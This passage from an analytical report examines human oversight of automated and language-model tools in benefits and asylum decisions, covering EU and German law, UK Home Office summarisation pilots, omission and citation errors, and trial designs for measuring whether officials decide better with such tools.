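Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which covers benefit claims, allows full automation if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must also take account of relevant facts that the person reports but the automatic procedure would miss, such as those in the woman's letter about her sick child. Pilving and Mikiver describe the German approach as a duty to correct the automated result by hand when further circumstances emerge.

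Neither section regulates a decision that an official formally makes by following a program. *Das Recht auf menschliche Entscheidung* (Mund, 2022) distinguishes human decisions that automation supports from human decisions that automation leads. This distinction fits the problem better than one between human and machine decisions, because an official can take part in every case and still follow the program throughout.

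The table shows what the office would need if it removed the official from two of the tasks in the woman's claim.

| Law | Calculating her benefit from her income | Cutting it after the missed appointment |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A law that authorises automation and protects claimants | The same, with further conditions if the decision uses the child's health data |
| UK rules | Information, and ways to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result | The same, with stricter limits if the decision uses health data |
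| German Social Code | No reason for an official to handle the case, and attention to any relevant facts she reports | An official, because her explanation gives a reason to handle the case individually |

The GDPR also applies in Germany, so an office there has to meet both sets of conditions.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the risk of over-reliance, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the public body using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

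The Act's high-risk list includes AI systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to reduce or withdraw them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems on that list, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

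Article 14 guarantees officials the means to intervene, but it cannot guarantee them the time. It may also not cover some programs in this field, because the Act's introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. That exclusion could apply to MR-ABW, the program whose incomplete sanction texts Dutch officials left unchanged. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind.

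### Officials who could change the result

A formal power to intervene can achieve little, as Poland's experience shows. From 2014, its labour offices used a program to place each unemployed person in one of three profiles, based on their answers in an interview. The profile determined what help the person could receive, and people in the third profile had the fewest options. Officials could change the profile, but did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

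We cannot tell from this figure alone how many profiles were wrong. But if the program had misplaced only 5 per cent of people, officials would have missed at least four out of five mistakes, even if every change they made was a correction. Lack of time, worry about a supervisor's reaction or trust in the computer could each explain such a result, and each would need a different remedy.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, determined which data the offices collected. The ruling did not settle how much an official must do to make a profile his or her own decision. Parliament abolished profiling in 2019.

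### Avola and the cost of disagreeing

A Dutch case suggests how office routines might discourage officials from using their power. Avola is a rule-based system that helps municipal caseworkers decide whether people are eligible for benefits. The municipality's public register of algorithms emphasises that the caseworker makes the final decision.

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with four municipal employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations to find out what the register left out. The researchers used a method from safety engineering that starts with a possible harm, such as a wrongly refused benefit. They mapped who controls each part of the process, then looked for actions, or failures to act, that could lead to the harm.

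In one scenario, Avola receives outdated information from a government register and wrongly recommends a refusal. The caseworker accepts the recommendation, assuming that a program that "implements the law" must be right. Everyone has kept to their formal role, but a person loses a benefit because of an old database entry.

A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers might have too little time to disagree with Avola, and they might also have to justify each departure in writing while quality assurance staff check whether it was warranted. The study did not observe whether these conditions existed. None of its eight participants was a caseworker, and it did not measure how often caseworkers departed from the recommendations or how long it took them.

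The concern about quality checks is still serious. In the invented office, officials changed 80 of the model's 1,000 proposals, 30 of them wrongly, and accepted 54 wrong proposals. Reviewers who examined only the 80 changed proposals could find at most 30 mistakes and would miss the other 54, almost two-thirds of the total.

Reviewers should check both the cases where officials depart from the program's proposal and the cases where they accept it. Checking departures finds more mistakes per file, because in this office 37.5 per cent of departures are wrong and only about 6 per cent of acceptances are. But if reviewers checked only departures, officials would soon learn that a supervisor may question them for disagreeing with the program and never for agreeing with it. When reviewers select accepted proposals to check, they should take more from claims that need judgment.

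Complaints may not correct the imbalance. De Troya and colleagues report that the municipality passes a complaint to the caseworker responsible, who may have accepted the faulty recommendation. In its own assessment of Avola, the municipality recorded no error rate and described errors as too marginal to quantify. If nobody counts the mistakes or compares complaints, each mistake can look like an isolated case.

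### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green made the most far-reaching criticism of such arrangements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people often cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The experiments on over-reliance partly support this conclusion. Requiring an official to check the system can then make matters worse by giving the public a false sense of security and letting an authority defend a flawed system by pointing to that official. If something goes wrong, the official may take the blame for a choice that managers and suppliers made.

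*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) also draws on this argument, noting that a reviewer may legitimise an output instead of correcting it. The entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register that describe risks as very small because staff can always intervene illustrate Green's point well.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could go ahead. For instance, a municipality buying a sanctions program would first have to show its council how often officials notice when a draft ignores the claimant's circumstances.

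Early control has an advantage because a system in use is difficult to remove. Dedyaev describes MiDAS, a Michigan program for detecting unemployment benefit fraud that falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Michigan introduced it with one administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a settlement of 20 million dollars.

But approval in advance also has weaknesses. Poland's parliament had authorised the profiling of unemployed people, and elected councillors may care more about savings than about error rates. Green's demand for evidence would help, as long as someone on the council can judge the evidence. Even a good test before adoption cannot cover every circumstance that claimants will later describe.

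The main reason to keep officials in individual cases is that they can respond to circumstances the model doesn't cover. Pilving and Mikiver point out that a program can consider only the information in its system, whereas an official can look for more. They give the example of someone who has exercised regularly for years but has just broken a leg. A person whose case falls within the model's margin of error is still entitled to a lawful decision, however accurate the model is on average. An official can also soften a harsh rule in an individual case, whereas changing a rule in the program means redesigning the program, as Dedyaev observes.

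The Allegheny County screeners had their own sources of information and caught some of the faulty scores, which shows that human review can work in practice. Green's argument is therefore a more convincing reason to stop treating review as proof that a system is safe than to abolish it. An authority can require evidence before it adopts a program and keep officials for the facts and judgments that the program cannot settle. It should not approve a poor program on the grounds that an official will catch its mistakes.

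### Working rules for the office

The office can turn these requirements into rules about signatures, time, effort, protection and records.

**The person who assessed the case should sign the decision.** A manager who approves 50 letters at the end of the day has not assessed any of the cases. If a specialist decides about the household and another official about the cut, the file should name both. If the law allows the office to automate a routine decision fully, the letter should state that no official decided it. This is more honest than a nominal signature, and it also lets the claimant know that she may have a right to human intervention.

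**The office sets time by the type of claim.** Suppose a routine claim needs 5 minutes of an official's time and a claim that needs judgment takes 40. With 800 routine claims and 200 that need judgment, the invented office needs 800 × 5 + 200 × 40 = 12,000 minutes, an average of 12 minutes per claim. If managers set that average as the target for every claim, officials will have less than a third of the time they need for the hard ones. The total time budgeted would be right, but officials could meet the target only by accepting proposals they had not properly considered.

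**Accepting a proposal and departing from it should take similar effort.** The screen should not preselect "joint household". After either answer, the program should calculate the rate and update the letter, and the official should write down the facts that decided the question. If accepting takes one minute and departing takes 16, an official who departs from five proposals a day spends 75 minutes more on them than a colleague who accepts them.

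Dropping the written justification for overrides would also make accepting and overriding the model's proposal equal work, but arbitrary or discriminatory overrides would be harder to detect. It is better to require a short reason for either choice. At three minutes each, reasons for the 200 claims that need judgment take 10 hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000. For routine calculations, officials need only confirm the entries.

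**Officials can depart from a proposal without risking their position.** The office should not set a maximum or a target number of overrides, and supervisors should discuss the reasons for a decision rather than whether it differs from the program's. The office should not penalise an official who departed in good faith and recorded the reasons merely because an appeal succeeds. Nor should it automatically excuse an official who followed the program, because accepting the proposal would then remain the safer choice. Someone other than the official who made the decision should handle any complaint about it.

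Protection must also continue after the decision. If an official reports that the program keeps treating occasional rent payments as proof of a joint household, the office should record the report and name someone who must answer it. Otherwise the official has to correct the same mistake in every new claim.

**The office keeps the proposal, the decision and the reasons separately.** If it stores only the final letter, nobody can tell later what the program proposed or what the official changed. For the woman's claim, the record might contain the following.

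| | Household | Missed appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Joint household, rate of 714 | Cut of 20 per cent |
| Grounds for the proposal | A second adult lives at the address and pays towards the rent | She did not attend |
| Decision | No joint household, rate of 1,000 | No cut |
| Official's reasons | The other adult paid about 100 in three of the past eight months and eats with her once a week | Her child was ill that morning, as she explained in her letter |

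The record should also include the official's name, the date, the version of the program and the documents the official opened. The program should save its proposal before the official can edit it. Otherwise, the official's corrections may erase the program's mistake from the file, so that the developers never learn about it.

The office needs the same record when the official accepts a proposal. If the official finds a joint household, the record needs to give a reason the woman can respond to, rather than "Agreed with the system". If the reason is "The other adult has paid half the rent every month since March", she can respond with her bank statements.

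## Letting a language model read the file and draft the decision

An official has to know what is in the file to give reasons like these. The woman's file might run to 60 pages, with her application, payslips, bank statements, notes of telephone calls and the letter about her sick child. A language model can read all of it, find the rules that apply and draft the decision in about a minute. The official then learns about the case mainly from what the model selected.

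Omissions are hard to notice in a model's summary. If the summary leaves out a letter about a child, for example, the official sees no sign that the letter exists and would have to read the file to find it, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

The work usually goes through five steps:

1. The program retrieves the documents and passages that seem relevant.
2. The model summarises them.
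3. The program links each statement to the page it came from.
4. The model drafts the decision and the reasons for it.
5. The official checks the draft against the file.

A fact can be lost at several of these steps. Suppose retrieval finds an important passage 98 per cent of the time, the summary keeps it 95 per cent of the time, and the draft uses it 97 per cent of the time. If the losses are independent, the passage reaches the letter in only about 90 per cent of cases (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97), even though each step would look accurate if tested separately.

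### Finding the policy

When a collection of documents is large, a retrieval program typically splits it into passages, ranks them by how closely they match a question, and gives the model only the best matches. The woman's letter might mention "a temperature of 39" but not the word "appointment", so a search for reasons for missed appointments could rank it below the office's standard reminder. Current models can take in a whole 60-page file, which avoids this problem, but an agency may have far too many policy documents for that.

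The British interior ministry, the Home Office, has two language-model tools for asylum claims. One, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot between October and December 2024, in which 50 officials with the tool logged 270 cases and 30 without it logged 214. Those with the tool spent 37 minutes less per case researching country conditions: 12 minutes less before the interview and 25 minutes less when writing the decision.

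Users reported that the tool gave enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries, and 79 per cent of survey respondents were confident that it represented the notes accurately. But an official who has not read a note is poorly placed to judge this. The notes are also summaries of other sources, so the tool produces "summaries of summaries", as Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out. The group, which campaigns on digital rights, wants to ban AI from immigration decisions, but its point does not depend on that aim, because a qualification in the original source can be lost each time the text is shortened.

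The borders inspector's report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), found less enthusiasm once the tool was in general use, and that its effectiveness and reliability "were varied". In a staff survey in the summer of 2025, about 40 per cent of the 137 officials who gave an opinion thought AI tools had made them more productive, and 28 per cent disagreed. Of the 138 who gave an opinion on whether the tools provided accurate and relevant information, 52 per cent agreed that they did and 15 per cent disagreed. The survey is only a rough guide, because the questions covered every AI tool and some respondents must have used none.

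Approving a good search tool does not stop officials from using others. Tuckett found that some had used Copilot and ChatGPT for decision letters and interviews, against the ministry's rules. Courts have also found references to sources that do not exist. In a case before the Upper Tribunal in July 2026, a woman feared that her husband would kill her if she returned to Morocco. The ministry had refused her claim based on a July 2021 policy note, according to which Morocco offered women like her enough protection. The judge could not find the note, and the ministry's own country policy team could not confirm it. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* reports that he concluded it had apparently never existed. Mach's *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (2026) describes a Canadian decision that a Federal Court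 judge considered undermined by a citation to a nonexistent source.

People also make citation errors, so a citation to a nonexistent document does not prove that a language model wrote the text. In either case, a program can easily check every cited document against the policy database and block the letter if any are missing. This check cannot establish that a real document supports what the letter claims.

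### Summarising the interview

The ministry's other tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can exceed 50 pages. The ministry tried it in two units over two eight-week periods in 2024. In the first period, 60 officials received summaries and 15 did not; in the second, 45 did and 15 did not. Across both periods, the officials logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without.

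Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies about 49 minutes per case compared with 72 for the others. The figures rely on officials' reports of their own work, and the ministry chose the units because they were available. Among 26 survey respondents, 77 per cent thought the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries.

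A minister told Parliament in April 2026 that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). But Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) points out that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reviewing transcripts. Officials therefore saved time to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript. How much this matters depends on whether the official conducted the interview. An official who did so last week may need only a reminder, and several users described the summary as a refresher. But an official who has never met the claimant cannot notice from memory that the summary has left something out.

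### Time saved and decisions made well

The evaluation found no sign that either tool had made decisions better or worse. This finding is much weaker than the one about time.

Reviewers compared the quality of a sample of decisions from each group. The evaluation does not give the size of the samples, but even a review of every logged case in the summarising pilot could have missed a moderate effect. If about 60 per cent of decisions pass such a review, the smallest difference that the reviewers could have distinguished from chance is roughly

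1.96 × √[0.6 × 0.4 × (1/334 + 1/95)] ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. A tool that spoiled one decision in 20 would probably have gone unnoticed.

The assumption of 60 per cent is realistic. Tuckett put the share of satisfactory decisions at 54 per cent for the year to October 2025, and the ministry's analysis put it at 62 per cent. The reviews may also be unreliable. In the year that included the pilots, senior caseworkers checked the specialists who assess officials' work and rated only 28 per cent of their assessments of decisions as satisfactory.

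A bigger problem is that technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot's officials never saw them. The comparison therefore concerned decisions made with checked summaries, but in routine use specialists check only a small sample.

The evaluators interviewed 11 users of the summaries to find out about over-reliance, and none thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. The interviews provide little evidence about omissions, because users can't report how an omission affected their decision if they never saw the missing fact.

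### After the rollout

All asylum officials have had the policy tool since July 2025 and the summarising tool since April 2026. Both use GPT-4o, a model from 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the tools' error rates should not be taken as typical of current models. But an authority may keep using an old model for years, exposing the people whose cases it decides to that model's errors.

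Between April and July 2026, the ministry's specialists assessed 203 summaries and failed 45 of them (22 per cent). In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, about 15 per cent of the original sample. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports both figures and the group's comparison with the 9 per cent in the pilot.

The comparison is uncertain because the specialists may not have applied the same standard both times. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In the later checks, a summary fails if specialists consider it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. Illingworth found that they also score whether it left out the most important facts, but that a low score for this does not make it fail. A summary of the woman's file that described her rent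 and earnings correctly but left out her letter could therefore pass. The share of summaries with a serious omission could be higher than the failure rate.

Officials can report faulty summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The ministry has not disclosed how many summaries it produced in that time. If there were 10,000, and 15 per cent were faulty, officials would have received 1,500 faulty summaries and reported fewer than one in 200. They may have noticed others without reporting them. Either way, an office cannot estimate its error rate from such reports. The ministry has stopped testing the policy tool.

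The minutes saved per case have not yet led to faster decisions overall. Open Rights Group calculated that the average monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. Staff turnover was high and many other things changed in that year, so these figures do not establish that the tools slowed decisions. Even so, they are a reason why an authority should not calculate its overall gain by multiplying the minutes saved per case by the number of cases.

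According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the ministry maintains that trained caseworkers make the decisions, and it has promised updated evaluations. A larger evaluation would be much more valuable if it used unscreened summaries.

### What a model tends to miss

A language model is more likely to leave out some things than others. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system for so long. Each family had a plan with goals, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The researchers used the language model Llama 3.1 to pick out the caseworkers' notes that were relevant to these goals, and labelled the same notes by hand to see how well it did.

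The model, Llama 3.1, could help show whether a family was making progress towards its goals. It missed developments that took a social worker's judgment to recognise, which were the ones practitioners most wanted help with. Llama 3.1 is an older model, and a stronger one might do better. But part of the difficulty is in writing the instruction, since nobody can list in advance everything that might turn out to matter.

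A model can probably find every rent payment in the woman's file, because the office can describe what it is looking for. But the model might miss a remark in a telephone note that the other adult is only staying until a flat becomes free. An official who knows how people come to share a household would see at once why that matters.

### Reasons written after the result

A claimant reads the reasons to find out why the authority decided as it did. A language model can write convincing reasons for either outcome, and an official can ask for whichever one is needed. For the missed appointment, suppose that the woman did not telephone on the day. One draft might read:

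> You did not attend and did not contact us that morning. We have considered your child's illness, but a short call would have been possible.

The other might read:

> Your child fell ill on the morning of the appointment and you explained this in writing soon afterwards. A reduction would not be reasonable.

Both drafts mention the illness and sound carefully considered. Neither is evidence that anyone weighed the illness against the missing telephone call, because the model would have produced the opposite text just as easily. Older systems produced incomplete standard texts, but a supervisor could at least see what was missing. A language model fills the gaps with sentences about the particular child, so a supervisor who looks for signs of individual treatment will find them even if nobody weighed the case.

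Officials were writing their reasons after making up their minds long before computers could help them. But writing the reasons tests the decision to some extent, because an official who cannot find a decent argument for a cut may start to doubt it. A model that always produces one removes that test.

Fluent text may also be persuasive in itself. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, 100 people in the UK said how willing they would be to act on pieces of legal advice. Those who did not know the source were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer, and a second experiment with 78 people had the same result. In the third, 110 people could tell the language model's text from the lawyers' more often than chance. The participants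 were not lawyers, and the experiments measured their willingness to act on the advice, not whether it was right. Officials who know the law may be harder to persuade, but claimants deciding whether to appeal are in much the same position as the participants.

### Two orders of work on the sanction

The office can reduce this risk by settling who writes first. The table compares two ways of dealing with the 20 per cent cut.

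| | The official notes first | The model drafts first |
|---|---|---|
| Opening step | The model lists the passages about the appointment without suggesting an outcome | The model reads the file and drafts a letter that imposes the cut |
| Facts | The official reads the passages and notes that the child was ill and that the woman did not telephone | The official reads the draft and perhaps opens the pages it refers to |
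| Weighing | The official notes why the illness counts for more than the missing call | The official considers whether the draft's reasons are good enough |
| Letter | The model turns the notes into a letter | The official edits the draft or accepts it |
| If the model overlooked her letter | The field for her explanation is empty, so the official has to search or ask her | The draft looks complete |
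| Record | Notes with an earlier time than the draft | The draft and any changes |

When the model drafts first, the official asks whether anything is wrong with the letter instead of whether the person concerned should lose 200. A letter can contain no mistakes and still contain a decision that the official would not have made.

The Home Office pilots did not compare these orders of work, and experiments on deciding before seeing a proposal have had mixed results. The case for writing notes first therefore rests mostly on what the law requires of a discretionary decision. If the woman appeals, the notes can show a court that the official had these reasons before the letter was written. If notes take five extra minutes for each of the 200 claims in every 1,000 that need judgment, they would add about 17 hours of work per 1,000 claims in the hypothetical office.

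Even when the official writes notes first, a model asked to write a clear and complete letter may add a reason that the official never had, for instance that the woman had ignored an earlier reminder. The program should mark every reason in the draft that is not in the notes, and the official should then either delete it or check it before adopting it. It also helps to ask the model separately to list whatever in the file points to the other outcome. This request should leave out the official's notes, because the trial with doctors showed how readily a model's analysis follows an answer it has already seen.

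For the income calculation, the model can draft first without much risk. Fixed rules determine the amount, so the official can compare each line of the letter with the payslips and the rule-based program's result.

### Links to pages

The Home Office's pilot summaries had no page references, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. As a result, some officials saved little time. Links would let them go straight to the passage, but a statement with a correct link can still be misleading. Suppose the woman's summary contains the statement "The other adult contributes regularly to the rent (page 22)". Page 22 does list payments, but only three in eight months. A program can confirm that the page exists and that a quoted phrase appears on it, but the official has to decide whether "regularly" is fair.

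There is little evidence that links improve decisions, since the test of the debt-case assistant did not measure the effect of its highlighted passages separately. Links also cover only what the summary includes, so it would be useful to list the pages that no statement refers to. If the woman's letter is on page 41 and the summary refers to nothing between pages 38 and 45, an official who checks the listed pages would find the letter.

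### Lists of missing and conflicting evidence

A list of missing evidence has an entry for each fact the law requires for the decision, while a summary usually starts from what is in the file. For the sanction, the list might contain the following.

| Required fact | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| Notice of the appointment | Copy of the invitation, page 35 |
| The claimant's explanation | Letter, page 41 |
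| Earlier missed appointments | Conflict: none on page 12, one on page 30 |
| Effect of a cut on the household | Nothing found |

The screen should show "nothing found" rather than "none", because the model may have missed the passage. When two pages conflict, it should show both and leave the choice to the official, because a summary that hides the conflict would be more dangerous, even if it were easier to read.

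Moon and colleagues' results suggest that such a list would work best for facts the office can define in advance. It would have no entry for the flat that is about to become free. Its effect on decisions is unknown because the Home Office pilots did not include such a list.

### Showing the summary to the claimant

The woman would notice immediately if a summary left out her sick child, so she is probably the best person to check it. Asylum claimants in Britain can correct the record of their interview, but the ministry does not tell them that it has used AI or show them the summary. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) warns that failing to let people correct mistakes in summaries about them may breach data protection law.

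Where the law already requires a hearing, the office could send the summary with the invitation to comment. This would take some time and would not help everyone equally. Claimants who have limited English or struggle with official letters may miss an omission or be afraid to point it out. The office should therefore not treat a claimant's silence as evidence that the summary is complete.

### Reading some files in full

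Every safeguard described so far depends on someone noticing a problem in an individual case. To find out how often summaries leave out something important, the office needs people to read some files in full. Each reader should write down the important facts before seeing the summary, because someone who reads the summary first is likely to look for the facts it mentions. The reader should then record omissions separately from false statements, and a serious omission should be enough to fail a summary.

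Checking the summaries takes a moderate amount of time. If summaries save 23 minutes on each of 1,000 claims, the office gains about 383 hours. Reading 60 randomly chosen files in full, at 72 minutes each, takes 72 hours, just under a fifth of the time saved. If nine of the 60 summaries lack an important fact, the rate in the sample is 15 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 26 per cent. That estimate is precise enough to decide whether officials can rely on the summaries, but the office would need several hundred readings to tell whether next year's model is slightly better, or whether summaries are worse for claimants who write in a second language.

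## Testing the official and the model together

An office can judge its summaries by counting the omissions in a sample, but this does not show how good the resulting decisions are. An official may phone the claimant and discover what a summary left out, or may reject a good proposal. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) explain in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that a program's accuracy alone does not show what happens once people use it.

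A short formula connects the two. If *p* is the share of proposals that are right, *a* the share of right proposals that officials accept, and *c* the share of wrong proposals that they correct, then

joint accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*.

Suppose that 90% of the model's proposals are right (*p* = 0.90), and that officials accept 97% of the right proposals (*a* = 0.97) and correct 30% of the wrong ones (*c* = 0.30). In 1,000 cases, officials accept 873 of the 900 right proposals and replace the other 27 with wrong decisions. They also correct 30 of the 100 wrong proposals. The office ends up with 903 right decisions, compared with 900 if officials had accepted every proposal.

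Officials improve on the model only if *c* ÷ (1 − *a*) is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Here the two figures are 10 and 9, so the officials barely improve on it. If the office buys a model that is right 95 per cent of the time and the officials' habits stay the same, it will get about 937 decisions right. That is more than 903, but fewer than the 950 it would get by accepting every proposal.

The formula assumes that rejecting a right proposal produces a wrong decision. This is true of the woman's income, because only one amount is correct, but it may not be true of the cut for the missed appointment, where imposing it and waiving it could both be lawful. If a third of the 27 rejections led to another lawful decision, the total would be 912. The share *c* counts only successful repairs, so it excludes cases where an official notices that a rate of 714 is wrong but replaces it with another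 wrong figure.

The override rate, like the agreement rate, shows none of this. The officials in the example changed 57 decisions, or 5.7 per cent. At that rate, the office could have got as few as 843 decisions right, if officials had changed only right proposals, or as many as 957, if they had changed only wrong ones. Under British guidance described in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), reviewers should not apply recommendations "routinely". That is sensible, but an official who checked every proposal perfectly would agree with this model nine times out of ten.

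### Agreeing on what counts as correct

The office needs a written standard before it can count correct decisions. Groothuis's checklist for the Dutch files is a good example because it covers procedure and reasons as well as the outcome. A decision that gets the amount right but lacks proper reasons should count as correct in the total for outcomes and incorrect in the total for reasons.

The developers of MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on antibiotics, needed three studies to find a fair standard. They counted advice as correct if experts with the same information agreed with it. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, the project's own account, they chose this standard over patient recovery because patients sometimes die after the best available treatment and recover after a poor one. A benefits office has a similar reason to judge decisions on the evidence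 that the official had or should have obtained, since a claimant may produce a new document months later.

In the first two studies, experts approved of about 75 per cent of MYCIN's advice. This disappointed the developers, who had wanted at least 90 per cent. But the experts knew they were judging a computer, and some of their comments reflected opinions about the proper role of computers in medicine. Nobody had measured how often the experts would approve of another doctor's advice.

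In the third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight specialists rated prescriptions without knowing the source of each one. There were ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, the one the patient had actually received, and those of seven Stanford doctors and a medical student. The specialists, who came from other institutions, made their own recommendation for each case before rating the prescriptions, which were in random order and a standard format. They accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions, an average of 55.5 per cent of those from five members of the Stanford faculty, and 30 per cent of the student's.

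This was a fair test of MYCIN's advice, although ten cases are very few. It did not measure whether doctors prescribe better with MYCIN, and an office has to find out whether its officials decide better with a model.

Any two specialists also gave different verdicts on whether a prescription was acceptable about 41 per cent of the time. In 15 of the 800 ratings, a specialist rejected a prescription identical to their own recommendation, perhaps because of the dose, which they were supposed to ignore.

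An office can copy most of this design. It removes names and all signs of the program from a sample of decisions and puts them in a standard format. Two experienced lawyers decide each case themselves before they see and review the original decision. A third lawyer settles disagreements, and the office reports how often the first two disagreed. The specialists' three ratings also suit discretionary decisions. Reviewers of the 20 per cent cut could record that they would have decided the same way, that they would have decided differently but consider the decision lawful, or that they consider it unlawful.

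### Comparing officials with and without the program

The reviewers should judge what officials decide without the program, what the program proposes, and what officials decide with it, all on comparable cases. The proposals are the easiest to obtain, because the program can run on every case and store its proposal even when the official does not see it. The fairest way to compare the officials' decisions is to choose at random which cases they see with a proposal, so that hard cases are equally likely to end up in either group.

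*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used this design for bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of 1,891 cases, a judge received a risk assessment with a recommendation to demand cash bail or release the person without it. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of these cases, compared with 69.9 per cent of the cases where the judge had not seen it. But in the trial's interim data, the judge made about as many mistakes with the recommendations as without them.

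Nobody knows how people would have behaved if the judge had not demanded cash bail, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how well the recommendations alone would have performed. The range was still narrow enough to show that always following them would have led to more unnecessary demands for cash. A benefits office can more easily test proposals about joint households, because reviewers can judge a proposal from the file whether or not an official adopted it.

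A trial that randomly selects the cases in which officials can consult a model may be lawful even where full automation is not, since an official still decides every case. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial, with 4,681 cases at an American child protection agency. Teams of social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and could consult a risk score for randomly chosen families. Children in those families later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. This is strong evidence because hospital records do not depend on the social workers' opinion of their decisions.

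For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not include a group of families for whom the algorithm alone decided. They instead estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, and concluded that the workers who had its score probably did better. If an office's lawyers object even to withholding the program from some claimants, the office can choose at random which teams receive it first, or run the comparison on closed cases.

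### Officials who change as they use the program

In both trials, the same people decided some cases with the program and others without it. This can distort the comparison, because people who have used a program for months may work differently even when it is switched off. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated use.

The total effect of using a program is the sum of the immediate effect of using it for the first time and the habituation effect, which is the further change that comes from having used it before. If a program raises officials' accuracy by 4 percentage points at first but habituation lowers it by 5, they end up 1 point less accurate than they would have been without it, though a short pilot would show only the initial gain.

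Wang and Baiocchi also calculate how far a trial can be wrong if it randomises by case. In one of their models, officials agree with the program more often the more they have used it, whether it is right or wrong. In a long trial, the estimated gain is then too low by

(1 − *s*) × (2*p* − 1) × *b*,

where *s* is the share of cases with the program, *p* is again the share of right proposals, and *b* is the increase in agreement that comes from constant use. With *s* = 0.5, *p* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.1, the error is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. That is more than ten times the gain of 0.3 points in the office with 903 right decisions.

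The solution is to randomise officials instead of cases. In the design that Wang and Baiocchi recommend, some officials always have the program, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. The decisions of those who lose it show whether they have become worse at deciding unaided, which the Polish colonoscopy study could not establish with certainty. But in simulations of the model above, the design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the total effect more accurately than randomising by case, even when past use had a strong influence. When the influence was weaker, it needed more than 800. Few municipalities have that many benefit officials, but those that share a program could run a trial together.

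### Results by type of case and group

An overall result can hide large differences between types of case. Suppose that, as in the earlier sorting example, 800 of the 1,000 cases are routine claims and 200 need judgment.

| | Claims | Right proposals | Right proposals rejected | Wrong proposals corrected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 776 | 22 | 2 | 756 |
| Needing judgment | 200 | 124 | 5 | 28 | 147 |
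| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 27 | 30 | 903 |

The officials' changes result in 20 fewer right decisions on routine claims and 23 more on the others, a difference that cannot be seen in the total of 903. The fairly clear remedy is for officials to change fewer routine calculations and spend the time on claims that need judgment.

The net gain of 3 right decisions is also uncertain. Only the 57 changed decisions affect the comparison with accepting everything, so the 95 per cent interval for the gain is roughly 3 ± 1.96 × √57, or from about 12 fewer right decisions to 18 more. Even after reviewing all 1,000 cases, the office could not tell whether its officials generally help.

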